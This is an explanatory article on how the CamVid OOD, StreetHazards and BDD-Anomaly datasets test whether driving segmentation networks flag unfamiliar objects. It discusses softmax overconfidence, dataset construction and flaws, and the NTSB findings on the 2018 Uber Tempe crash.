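# CamVid, StreetHazards and BDD100K: testing whether driving systems recognise unfamiliar objects

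## Why test a driving system on objects it was never taught?

CamVid, StreetHazards and BDD100K are collections of street images seen from a driver's position and labelled with what they contain. Researchers use them to train and test the software that interprets a vehicle's camera images, and also to measure whether that software detects kinds of objects that never appeared in its training. Cars on public roads do meet such objects, and nobody can list them all in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) gives lost cargo, wildlife and road debris as examples.

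The software performs semantic segmentation, which means it gives every pixel of an image a class label from a fixed list. In a photograph of a residential street, it labels the pixels as road, sidewalk, building or vehicle, and the vehicle pixels trace the outline of a parked car fairly exactly. An image of 1,280 by 720 pixels needs 921,600 labels. Engineers choose the classes on the list, which are called the known classes, and people label the training images with them. Training then adjusts the network until its labels match the human ones as closely as possible.

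A bear in the middle of the street is one of the awkward driving situations catalogued in Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues' *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021). The network's training list has no bear on it, but the network must label every pixel, so it gives each pixel of the animal a known label, perhaps pedestrian, vegetation or a mix of several. It may also label the animal as road, which is worse because road is where the car is free to drive. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, report that traditional segmentation models still often mislabel unfamiliar objects or overlook them. They trace both errors to the closed-set assumption that everything in view belongs to a class on the training list.

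### How a wrong label comes with high confidence

A wrong label would do less harm if a low confidence value always came with it. The arithmetic of the network's last step explains why that often fails to happen. For each pixel, a network with K known classes computes K raw scores, called logits, which can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

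p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities sum to one whatever the logits are, and the pixel takes the label of the class with the largest.

Suppose a network has only three classes and, for a pixel on a parked car, computes logits of 2 for road, 5 for vehicle and 1 for pedestrian. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 4.7%, 93.6% and 1.7%. Now suppose that for a pixel on the bear, every logit is five points lower, at −3, 0 and −4. The support for every class is much weaker, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities don't change. The network therefore classifies the bear pixel as vehicle with 93.6% confidence.

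Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, pointed to the exponential in the softmax formula as a further cause. It grows so fast that a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91% on random noise and 92% on printed characters. Unfamiliar inputs still tended to score lower than familiar ones, even where both scores were high: the network was more confident on a digit than on a printed character about 85% of the time. Softmax confidence is therefore a poor measure of how likely the network is to be right, but it carries some information about which inputs are unfamiliar.

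A mathematical result suggests that the problem comes partly from the network itself, not only from the choice of the last function. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLUs, simple units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that is scaled up far enough enters a region that extends to infinity, and it stays there as it is scaled further. The gap between the largest logit and the rest then grows without limit, so the softmax confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network's weights.

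Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no image can lie infinitely far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem makes overconfidence on a bear unsurprising but does not prove that it must occur. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older type of classifier, the radial basis function network, gives nearly even probabilities far from its training data, so not every classifier is overconfident there. The problem persists in the networks in actual use. *LARAD* (2026), a paper on detecting strange objects on roads, names softmax overconfidence as one of two pervasive problems in the field.

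Adding one more class for everything else may not solve this problem. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this approach. They used the probability of the background class, which covers whatever the other classes leave over, as a warning signal, and it performed poorly. They suggest that the background class may not correspond to rare visual features. A system learns this class from the leftovers of its training images, which need not look anything like a bear.

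### Strange objects, strange places, strange weather

An anomaly is an object or region in a test image that belongs to no known class, and anomaly segmentation is the task of marking its pixels. Researchers also call these pixels out-of-distribution (OOD), which generally means unlike the training data but here means belonging to no known class. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025) formalise this in *From Pixel to Mask*. The known and unknown classes do not overlap, and the detector must produce a mask that marks each pixel from an unknown class with 1 and every other pixel with 0. In practice, a detector first gives every pixel an anomaly score, which is higher where an anomaly is more likely, and a threshold then turns the scores into a mask.

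Researchers define "anomaly" and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. Shoeb and colleagues reserve "anomaly" for unusual members of a familiar category, such as an atypical vehicle, and "OOD" for entirely new categories. *DriveOSS* (2026), a recent driving dataset, restricts anomalies to physical obstacles that could cause a collision or obstruct navigation. Work on CamVid, StreetHazards and BDD100K mostly uses the two terms interchangeably.

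Whether something is an anomaly depends on the training data as much as on the thing itself. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, criticise older definitions for ignoring this. Under one of these definitions, a traffic jam was an anomaly, although BMW's and Daimler's automated systems operated only in traffic jams. By the same reasoning, a bear stops being an anomaly once engineers add enough labelled examples of bears to the training set.

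Two other problems resemble unfamiliar objects but need different tests. One is a familiar object in an odd place, such as Breitenstein and colleagues' example of a tree blown onto the street by a storm. Vegetation is a known class, so a network that labels by appearance alone may get every pixel right, though the car must still avoid the tree. A network that has learned to associate vegetation with the roadside may handle the fallen tree as badly as it would an unknown object. More generally, Schmidt and colleagues note that such scenes resemble unknown objects for a model that depends on location but pose no special difficulty for other models. *LARAD* calls violations of a scene's layout "logical anomalies" and criticises detectors that use only local texture for missing them.

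A driving system can also meet unfamiliar weather or light. Heavy snow, or rain in the dark, changes the whole image, but the objects in it are ordinary. Schmidt and colleagues separate this case from unfamiliar objects by what is missing from the training data. A new kind of object has a label with a probability near zero in that data, while a snowy scene has common labels but an appearance with a probability near zero. A detector that flags half of a snowy street has reacted to a real change, but a test of anomaly segmentation counts the flagged pixels as false alarms because they are still road and building.

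### What a car could do with a warning

The main reason to flag unfamiliar regions is safety. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that can detect something outside its training can fall back on a cautious policy or defer to human judgment. For a car, that means slowing down, stopping or handing control to a driver. The location of the unfamiliar region also matters, because a car should brake for an unknown object in its lane but not for one behind a fence. An alarm about the whole image cannot distinguish these cases, which is why Zhao and colleagues say driving needs segmentation rather than a yes-or-no verdict on each image.

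The argument assumes that the warning comes early enough, that the planning software acts on it, and that false alarms are rare enough that the car does not keep braking for nothing. If the car hands control to a person, that person has to be paying attention. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much can go wrong at these later stages.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using to test its own experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about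 44 mph. The system then changed its label for her repeatedly, as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
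| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each new label made the software discard the record of where she had been, so it never recognised that she was crossing the road. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. By design, the system did not brake hard when doing so could no longer prevent a collision. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at about 39 mph.

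The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because a cell phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate safety culture, the impaired pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, and weak state oversight of testing.

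The Tempe crash only partly illustrates the concern about unfamiliar objects. Pedestrians and bicycles were both known classes, but the system's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A test with exotic animals on the road would not have exposed this fault. The labels in the timeline also came from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), not from the segmentation of a camera image.

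The crash better illustrates what happens after a warning. Uber's system labelled the pedestrian "other", its label for unknown objects, several times. But the software treated anything with this label as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path, so marking her as unknown did not slow the car. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber later replayed the sensor data through revised software. By Uber's account, the new version would have classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The revisions described in the report include keeping an object's tracking history when its label changes and removing the one-second delay, but no new way of recognising unfamiliar objects.

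### Where labelled anomalies come from

Ordinary test sets cannot measure whether a network detects unfamiliar objects, because they use the same list of classes as the training set. The usual score compares the network's label for each pixel with the correct one. On a test set without animals, a network that reliably flags strange animals can therefore earn the same score as one that labels every animal a pedestrian. If a bear appeared in a picture, the annotators would have no class for it and would probably mark it as void, the label for pixels that the scoring leaves out. Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that most public driving datasets make this closed-world assumption, so researchers cannot use them to test for anomalies.

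A usable test needs images with the anomalous pixels marked, and some assurance that nothing similar appeared in training. Objects such as bears rarely appear on public roads, so photographing enough of them there would take a long time. The three datasets solve this problem in three different ways.

The easiest way to put an unfamiliar object in a test image is to cut it out of one photograph and paste it into another. The object's pixels are already known, so labelling them takes almost no extra work. However, a pasted object can have hard edges, the wrong orientation or light from the wrong side. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such cues make the task trivial, since a detector can find the seams without recognising anything strange about the object.

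Rendering the object in a simulator avoids visible seams between the object and the scene. The designer places a three-dimensional model in a virtual street, and the software redraws the whole scene with the same light on the model and its surroundings. But everything else in the picture is artificial too, and a detector that works on rendered streets may behave differently on real ones.

Holding out a class lets researchers test a network on unfamiliar objects using real images. They choose a class that an existing dataset already labels and move every image containing it from the training set to the test set, so the class is new to a network trained on the remaining images. Bogdoll and colleagues call the results "hypothetical" anomalies, an apt term because the objects are everyday ones that any working car would have in its training data.

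Researchers can also photograph real unusual objects, which avoids all three compromises. Bogdoll and colleagues describe datasets built by placing objects on roads or searching the web for suitable pictures, and *DriveOSS* records physically present items such as backpacks and bicycle helmets. But someone has to find or stage every scene, which limits how many different objects such a collection can hold.

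The three datasets introduce unfamiliar objects in different ways. CamVid is an older set of labelled driving images, and an adapted version, CamVid OOD, pastes an animal into every test image. StreetHazards uses a driving simulator to render out-of-place objects into virtual towns. BDD100K is a large collection of real driving images, and a version called BDD-Anomaly holds out a few rare classes from training, including motorcycles and trains.

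Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*, tested a detector called ObsNet on CamVid, StreetHazards and BDD100K. ObsNet is a second network that takes in the image and the segmentation network's internal signals, and predicts where the segmentation network's labels are wrong. They also ran ten other methods on the same data, so the paper is one of the few to compare results on pasted, rendered and held-out anomalies.

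## What does CamVid contain, and how were unfamiliar animals added to it?

CamVid, short for the Cambridge-driving Labeled Video Database, is the oldest and smallest of the three datasets. Gabriel Brostow, Julien Fauqueur and Roberto Cipolla built it in the late 2000s for ordinary scene recognition. In 2021, Besnier and colleagues added the animals to create CamVid OOD, which takes its streets, training images and nearly all its labels from the original database.

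### Ten minutes of driving, labelled by hand

Before CamVid, collections of labelled images consisted of separate photographs, and most had boxes around the objects instead of a label for every pixel. Brostow, Shotton and colleagues (2008), in *Segmentation and Recognition Using Structure from Motion Point Clouds*, needed video because they wanted to recognise the parts of a street from movement. They filmed 55 minutes of driving in daylight and 31 minutes at dusk. They then tracked points from frame to frame as the car drove forward and estimated where each point lay in space. From this they derived five cues, such as a point's height and its closest distance to the car's path. Buildings and trees usually stand some way back from that path.

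The project's web page, the University of Cambridge's *Motion-based Segmentation and Recognition Dataset*, describes the labelled part of CamVid as four video sequences, ten minutes long in total, recorded from a moving car at 30 frames per second. People labelled 701 frames by hand, taking one frame per second, except for about six seconds of one drive, where they took 15 per second. They painted every pixel with the colour of one of 32 classes, using a program that also logged each brush stroke and how long it took. A second person then checked each image.

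| Sequence | Light | Length | Labelled frames | Use in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq06R0 | day | 1:41 | 101 | training |
| seq16E5 | day | 3:24 | 204 | training |
| seq16E5, at 15 Hz | day | 0:06 | 101 | none |
| seq05VD | day | 2:51 | 171 | test |
| seq01TP | dusk | 2:04 | 124 | first half training, second half test |

Sequence seq05VD has 171 labelled frames, though the project page mistakenly lists 101. The page also lists 5,130 video frames for that sequence, which is 171 seconds at 30 Hz, and one frame was labelled per second. The total for all sequences is 701 only if seq05VD has 171. *Combining Appearance and Structure from Motion Features for Road Scene Understanding* (Sturgess, Alahari and colleagues, 2009) also gives 171.

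CamVid's creators tested three kinds of algorithm on it: multi-class object recognition, pedestrian detection, and label propagation, which carries labels from a frame to its neighbours. All three tasks concern objects on the class list.

### From 32 classes to 11

For their 2008 experiments, Brostow and colleagues cut the list to 11 classes, which later researchers also used: building, tree, sky, car, sign, road, pedestrian, fence, pole, sidewalk and bicyclist. Road covers 27.9% of the pixels, building 22.5% and sky 18.0%, but pedestrians cover only 0.6% and bicyclists 0.3%. Another 3.6% of the pixels are void.

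Small classes are harder to label correctly. Sturgess and colleagues labelled 83.8% of the test pixels correctly, compared with the 69.1% that Brostow and colleagues had reached a year earlier, but only 34.2% of pedestrian pixels and 8.1% of pole pixels. They attributed the pedestrian result to a lack of training data and the pole result to a processing step that merges thin objects with their surroundings.

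The usual split also dates from 2008. Two daytime sequences and the first half of the dusk sequence supply 367 training images (101 + 204 + 62). The third daytime sequence and the second half of the dusk sequence supply 233 test images (171 + 62). Brostow and colleagues left out the 101 frames labelled at 15 Hz. Later users added a validation set for choosing a system's settings before the final test. They took it from the version of CamVid prepared for SegNet, a segmentation network that Cipolla helped to develop. That version contains all 701 images, which leaves 101 for validation after the training and test images are taken out.

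Those 101 images are almost certainly the 15 Hz frames. If so, the validation set covers less than seven seconds of a single drive, and 204 of the training images come from the same drive. Settings that work well on such a narrow sample may not work well elsewhere.

Other versions of CamVid exist. CRIL's *CamVid*, a copy at a French computer science laboratory, has 369 training, 100 validation and 232 test images. The University of Waikato's copy has 700 images because it omits a label image from the test sequence seq05VD that contains colours matching no class. These differences are too small to change a result much, but two papers reporting CamVid scores may not have used exactly the same images.

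### Does a network trained on CamVid know what an animal is?

Pasted animals are a fair test only if the network has not learned a label for animals. That may not be the case, because one of the original 32 classes is Animal. It is not among the 11 classes, so its pixels must have been relabelled either as void or as another class.

Sturgess and colleagues describe their 11 classes as a subset of the 32 and ignore pixels that belong to none of them, so animals become void and a network learns nothing from them. Other versions merge classes instead of dropping them. MathWorks' *Semantic Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2018), a programming tutorial, follows the SegNet paper and combines cars, pickup trucks, buses, trains and other moving objects into one Car class.

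*CamVid*, by lih627 on the code-sharing site GitHub, offers ready-made labels based on the MathWorks rule and lists the merged classes by colour. It includes the colour with red, green and blue values of 64, 128 and 64 in Pedestrian, and the table in CRIL's copy shows that this colour means Animal. A network trained on these labels therefore learns to label animals as pedestrians. If it then labels a pasted bear as a pedestrian, the test counts this as an error, even though the network was trained to do it.

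Besnier and colleagues do not state which rule produced their labels. Their network has 12 classes, evidently the original 11 plus void, so it may have learned something about animals even if animal pixels were labelled void. The effect is probably small, because pedestrian and void pixels together make up 4.2% of all pixels in the 2008 labels, and animals can account for only part of that. The training streets are also unlikely to have contained a zebra or a penguin. Still, anyone who trains on the merged labels should move the Animal pixels out of Pedestrian before using CamVid OOD.

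### How the animals got into the pictures

Besnier and colleagues found few datasets suitable for testing detectors on street scenes with anomalies. The closest was Fishyscapes, a benchmark that pastes objects into street images, but researchers had to submit their model to an outside server for evaluation. CamVid OOD uses the same method, and anyone can download its files, run the evaluation themselves and compare their scores with published results.

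They took the animals from an older image collection made for animal classification research. The 19 species are bear, cow, lion, panda, deer, coyote, zebra, skunk, gorilla, giraffe, elephant, goat, leopard, horse, cougar, tiger, sheep, penguin and kangaroo. For each of the 233 test images, they chose one animal and copied its pixels over a random part of the picture. They mention no attempt to soften the edges or match the lighting. In the label image, they marked the animal's pixels as a thirteenth class, which exists only in the test set. They left the 367 training images unchanged.

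Besnier and colleagues' release adds the altered images and their labels to the original CamVid folders and keeps the unaltered test images. Researchers can therefore run a detector on the same street with and without the animal, which few tests of this kind allow.

The animals were placed at random, so some of them float in the sky, where they are anomalies but not obstacles that a car needs to brake for. If the positions are spread evenly over the picture, about 28% of the animals are centred on the road and about 18% in the sky, based on the average share of the picture that each class covers.

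The animals were also added only to individual labelled frames, which are a second apart, and not to the video between them. CamVid OOD therefore cannot be used to test a detector that relies on movement to find unfamiliar objects, although CamVid began as a database for studying movement.

Public labels also have a drawback, because researchers can use them to tune a detector on the test itself. Besnier and colleagues trained their detector, ObsNet, on images with small artificial disturbances. They tried several strengths of disturbance and kept the one that scored best on CamVid OOD. This probably makes ObsNet's result on CamVid OOD slightly better than it would be on fresh images.

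### Does the pasting give the animal away?

The main objection to CamVid OOD is that pasting leaves visible seams and mismatched light. Hendrycks and colleagues, who made StreetHazards, raised it against Fishyscapes two years before CamVid OOD appeared. They estimated by eye that the light in a Fishyscapes image fell on the pasted object from a different direction than on the scene. They also pointed out that software for detecting doctored photographs is good at finding pasted objects. A photograph of a real animal on a road has no such traces, so a detector that depends on them could do well in the test but fail in traffic. The reasoning is sound, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure how much any detector depends on the traces.

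In an earlier experiment, described in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) pasted animals into street photographs and ran eight detectors on them. As a control, they also copied ordinary objects from street photographs and pasted each one elsewhere in the same photograph. A copied car is a familiar kind of object, and it comes from the same camera on the same day. A detector that responds only to unfamiliar kinds of object should therefore ignore it, while one that responds to pasting should flag it.

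One of the eight detectors was itself trained on street scenes with pasted objects, which came from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. The table compares its average precision with that of the other seven. A perfect detector scores 100, and guessing gives a score equal to the percentage of pixels that belong to the target objects.

| What the detectors had to find | Images | Detector trained on pasted objects | The other seven |
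|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted animals, enlarged or shrunk to fill at least 10% of the image | 369 | 87.9 | 13.1 to 34.3 |
| Pasted animals at their original size | 31 | 78.6 | 2.4 to 9.9 |
| Real animals in street photographs | 8 | 25.6 | 2.3 to 6.8 |
| Objects copied within the same image | 1,873 | 19.7 | 2.9 to 7.4 |
| Objects copied from another image in the same dataset | 288 | 7.6 | 2.2 to 4.6 |
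| Objects copied from a different dataset | 1,543 | 34.1 | 6.7 to 45.5 |

The detector trained on pasted objects scored 19.7 on same-image copies, far more than any of the others. Bevandić and colleagues concluded that part of its success with pasted animals came from recognising the pasting. It is hard to tell how large that part is by subtracting one score from the other, because the animals filled more of the picture than the minimum required of the copied objects, which makes a high average precision easier to reach. A copied object may also be out of place, like a car halfway up a wall, and a detector could react to that instead of the seam.

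Real animals give a more direct comparison. The same detector scored 78.6 on pasted animals at their original size and 25.6 on real ones, a fall of two thirds. Harder photographs may explain some of the fall, since most of the other detectors also did worse on real animals. But their scores were already low on pasted animals, and none fell by more than about 40%. Only eight photographs showed real animals, so the exact figure is unreliable, though the direction of the change agrees with the same-image control.

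The animals in CamVid OOD come from a different image collection, so the last row of the table is more relevant to it than the same-image control. In that row, two detectors scored 45.5 and 42.8 on objects from a different dataset, compared with about 3 on same-image copies. Both had learned to distinguish Cityscapes, a set of German street images, from ImageNet photographs. Bevandić and colleagues note that a single camera took all the Cityscapes images, and that a detector trained on them treated most pixels of a more varied street dataset as foreign. The two detectors had apparently learned to recognise the look of one camera's images. CamVid's images are similarly uniform, so a detector trained to distinguish them from other photographs could find the animals in the same way.

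The objection is much weaker for detectors that use only the output of an ordinary segmentation network. Three of the eight detectors worked this way, using softmax confidence, and they scored between 3 and 8 on all three kinds of copied object. They also found few of the pasted animals at original size, scoring 8 to 10. Pasting therefore mainly helps detectors trained on pasted objects or outside photographs, rather than making the task trivial for every detector, as Hendrycks and colleagues' argument would suggest. Comparing the two types on CamVid OOD would be unfair to the softmax methods.

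Besnier and colleagues' own scores provide little evidence about this. Their measures count every mislabelled pixel as something to find, including ordinary mistakes, and their network mislabelled about 18% of the pixels in CamVid OOD. They also tested ten of their eleven detectors on the unaltered CamVid images, where ordinary mistakes were the only thing to find. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random mislabelled pixel as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. For nine of the ten detectors, it differed by less than four points between the two sets of images. Softmax confidence, for example, scored 84.4% without animals and 83.2% with them. The exception was a method that uses the probability of the void class, whose score rose from 67.3% to 80.2%. A high score on CamVid OOD may therefore come mostly from finding blurred edges and mislabelled fences. A better check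 would be to paste cars from CamVid into the test images in place of the animals and see how many of the cars a detector flags.

### What one city and 233 animals can measure

CamVid's test images come from less than four minutes of driving. Frames one second apart often show the same buildings and parked cars, and the dusk images come from the second half of a drive whose first half is in the training set. A detector could do well on the test partly because its streets look so much like those in the training set.

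The small number of animals in CamVid OOD also makes it hard to distinguish detectors with similar results. If a detector found 90% of the 233 animals, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way even if the images were unrelated, so another detector that found 93% might not be better. Each species appears about 12 times on average, so missing one penguin would lower the detection rate for penguins by about eight points. The dataset therefore provides almost no support for claims about which animals are hard to detect.

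CamVid's labelled footage comes from the streets of one English city, by day and at dusk. When Brostow and colleagues trained an appearance-based classifier on the daytime images and tested it on the dusk images, it labelled 21.7% of the pixels correctly, compared with 66.5% when both training and test sets included day and dusk. Guessing according to how common each class is would have given about 20%. Modern networks are far stronger than this 2008 classifier, but CamVid OOD cannot be used to test how a detector handles such a change, because its training and test images share the same city and the same two kinds of light. A detector that raises false alarms at night or in other countries could still get a good score.

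## How was StreetHazards made, and what hazards does it contain?

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues made StreetHazards, a set of rendered street images containing many unfamiliar objects. They rendered the images to avoid the seams and mismatched light of pasted objects. StreetHazards is one half of the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark. The other half, BDD-Anomaly, has real streets but only three kinds of unfamiliar object. They published the final version of their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022.

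### From a 3D model to a labelled image

The images in StreetHazards come from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal Engine, a program for drawing video game worlds. A town in CARLA consists of three-dimensional shapes with colours and surface textures. To make an image, the engine works out which surface a virtual camera would see at each pixel, then computes the pixel's colour from that surface, the light and the weather.

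Steven Basart, one of the dataset's creators, writes in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) that adapting both programs took several months of development and testing. The team could then place a foreign object anywhere in a town and re-render the scene in the engine, so that the same sun lit the object and its surroundings. If the time of day changes or rain starts, the object's appearance changes with its surroundings. Basart also mentions chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens leaves along sharp edges. Rendering the object avoids the mismatched fringes that would come with an object cut from another camera's photograph.

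Labelling the images took almost no extra work. The engine determines which object is visible at each pixel in order to colour it, so it can record a label at the same time. StreetHazards has 7,656 labelled images, about eleven times as many as CamVid, and nobody had to label them by hand.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that proper light and orientation make the hazards much harder to detect than pasted ones. That is plausible, but a rendered hazard can still look out of place in the town. The hazards were not part of CARLA, which supplied the streets, but came from two outside collections of 3D models, the Digimation Model Bank Library and ShapeNetSem. If these models have plainer surfaces or finer detail than CARLA's own cars and buildings, a detector could flag them because of that difference in style.

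Bogdoll and colleagues explain that Fishyscapes guards against a similar problem by also including pasted objects from known classes. The same control would work in a simulator, where an ordinary parked car from an outside collection should not set off the detector.

### Six towns and twelve classes

Each town belongs to only one part of the dataset.

| Part | Towns | Images | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
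| Training | first, second and third | 5,125 | no |
| Validation | fourth | 1,031 | no |
| Test | fifth and sixth | 1,500 | yes |

Every image is 1,280 by 720 pixels. The 12 known classes are road, sidewalk, street lines, building, fence, wall, vegetation, pole, traffic signs, pedestrian, vehicle and background, which covers everything else. Sky has no class of its own, so it presumably counts as background. A thirteenth label marks the hazards and appears only in the test images.

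Training and testing in separate towns prevents a network from doing well just by memorising streets. According to the documentation for *Town 13*, a later CARLA map, this approach is ideal for exposing such overfitting. CamVid's usual split is less strict, because one half of its dusk drive is used for training and the other for testing. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the training images as an optional download, so researchers can also test a network trained on other streets.

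The 1,500 test images in StreetHazards contain only 250 different hazards, so each hazard appears in six images on average if every image has one. Bogdoll and colleagues list StreetHazards among the datasets whose images form sequences, so some images of the same hazard are probably near copies. If a detector found 90% of the hazards, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points for 1,500 unrelated images but about 3.7 points for 250 unrelated objects. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, and it is only slightly smaller than the margin for CamVid OOD's 233 images.

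### Kangaroos, submarines and fire trucks

Hendrycks and colleagues list the objects they inserted in an appendix. They include kangaroos, submarines, bathtubs and grenades. Some could turn up on a real road. Kangaroos are a familiar danger to drivers in Australia, and a bathtub can fall off a truck. A submarine is very unlikely to appear on a road, but including one tests whether a detector can flag an object no engineer would have thought of.

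Basart compares the number of anomaly types in four datasets: 250 in StreetHazards, 12 in Fishyscapes, 9 in Lost and Found (photographs of small objects on German roads) and 3 in BDD-Anomaly. These figures are not all directly comparable, because the 250 are individual models and the 3 are whole classes. Two bathtubs of different shapes would count as two types in StreetHazards, whereas two different motorcycles count as one in BDD-Anomaly. Even so, StreetHazards covers a much wider range than the 19 animal species of CamVid OOD.

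All 250 models share one label, so a researcher who wants to know whether a detector misses kangaroos more often than grenades has to sort the hazards in the images by hand.

The hazards also include motorcycles, trailers and fire trucks, although "vehicle" is a known class. If an anomaly is something that belongs to no known class, a fire truck is not an anomaly. A network that labels it a vehicle gives the answer most people would, and a car that treats it as one will probably behave sensibly. The test still counts it as a hazard, so a detector scores worse for giving it a low anomaly score.

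One defence of this choice is that a vehicle can look new to the network even though its class is familiar, as a fire truck does if the only traffic in the training towns is cars. Shoeb and colleagues use the word "anomaly" for this case, an atypical member of a known category. The defence fails for any type of vehicle that appears in the training towns, so anyone who uses the dataset should check the training images, particularly for motorcycles.

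Other datasets share this problem. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that the boundaries of some classes are fuzzy, such as those between cars, vans and rickshaws. But StreetHazards is simulated, so its designers chose the objects and could have left out the doubtful ones. The harm depends on how many of the 250 models are vehicles. Hendrycks and colleagues score each image separately and average the results, so an image whose only hazard is a fire truck can count heavily against a detector that correctly treats the truck as familiar.

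### Where the hazards stand

*Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (2021), a paper that tests a detector on StreetHazards, describes the placement as an attempt to reproduce plausible road scenarios. But Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that some sizes and places may be unrealistic. Bogdoll and colleagues overlaid the outlines of all the anomalies in each dataset to see where they lie. They found that most of the hazards in StreetHazards are in places that do not matter for driving, and that many have implausible positions or sizes.

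An oversized object covers more pixels, which may make it easier to find. A detector can pick out an object in an impossible place by its position as well as its unfamiliar appearance, because nothing in the training images stood there. The scores do not take position into account, so finding a bathtub on a roof counts as much as finding one in the lane ahead. A detector could therefore score well overall but do poorly on the few hazards that a car would need to avoid.

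Bogdoll and colleagues partly excuse the odd sizes and positions of the objects because such things do occur in the real world, for example on billboards. However, a car should ignore a picture of a giant kangaroo on a billboard. A detector that flags it correctly identifies an unfamiliar object, but the warning is useless to the driver.

Researchers could reduce the problem without rendering new images. The labels mark both the road and the hazards, so a short program could select the hazards that border on road pixels and score only those. The selection would be imperfect, since an object floating in front of the road also borders on it in the image, but it would give a better idea of how a detector handles obstacles.

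The placement also wastes one of the main advantages of a simulator. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that nobody can record real anomalies that would create a dangerous driving situation. In CARLA, a designer can safely put a bathtub 20 metres ahead of a moving car in the rain, and StreetHazards could have consisted mostly of such scenes.

StreetHazards is also of limited use for testing detectors that rely on movement. Unlike CamVid OOD, it shows hazards in successive frames, so a detector could compare how the hazard and the street shift as the camera advances. But Bogdoll and colleagues found the camera's motion rather inconsistent, as if someone had steered it by hand. A detector that expects the steady motion of a real car could do badly for that reason alone.

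### Do the test towns look unfamiliar too?

A detector may react to new scenery as well as to new objects. *ATTA* (2023), a paper on adapting detectors to new surroundings, reports that earlier detectors trained on the German city streets of Cityscapes often mistook new scenery in real photographs, such as villages, mountain roads, snow and fog, for anomalies. The same could happen in StreetHazards, because every test image comes from a town that the network has never seen.

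The scenery probably changes less than in those photographs, since Bogdoll and colleagues describe the CARLA towns as slight variations on the same theme. If the fifth and sixth towns are CARLA's Town 5 and Town 6, as their numbers suggest, they do have some distinctive features. According to the documentation pages *Town 5* and *Town 6*, the first is a city with a raised highway, large junctions and hills covered in conifers, and the second is a low-density town among conifers, with roads of four to six lanes.

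*DenseHybrid* (2022), which introduces a detector of the same name, gives separate results for the two test towns. The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the hazard pixels in one town and used that threshold in the other. They removed the ordinary label from every flagged pixel, then compared the result with the correct labels using intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels with that label in both the network's output and the correct answer, divided by the number with it in at least one of them. The final score is the average over the known classes, so false alarms lower it. As well as hazard labels, the calculation needs correct labels for the rest of the street, which Fishyscapes and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* do not provide.

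| Detector | Score in the fifth town | Score in the sixth town |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Largest logit | 39.6% | 44.5% |
| DenseHybrid | 46.1% | 45.3% |

The gap for softmax confidence is 7.5 points. Ordinary streets in the fifth town may look stranger to the network, which would cause more false alarms. The hazards in the sixth town may also be harder to find, which would lower the threshold they set for the fifth town and flag more ordinary pixels there. Ordinary labelling errors may also contribute, though DenseHybrid's nearly equal scores suggest that the fifth town is not simply harder to label.

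The choice of town therefore affects the results of some detectors, but this does not prove that scenery is the cause. The researchers also calculated an average weighted by the number of images in each town. Its value implies that the fifth town supplies about two thirds of the test images, so an overall score on StreetHazards depends mostly on that town.

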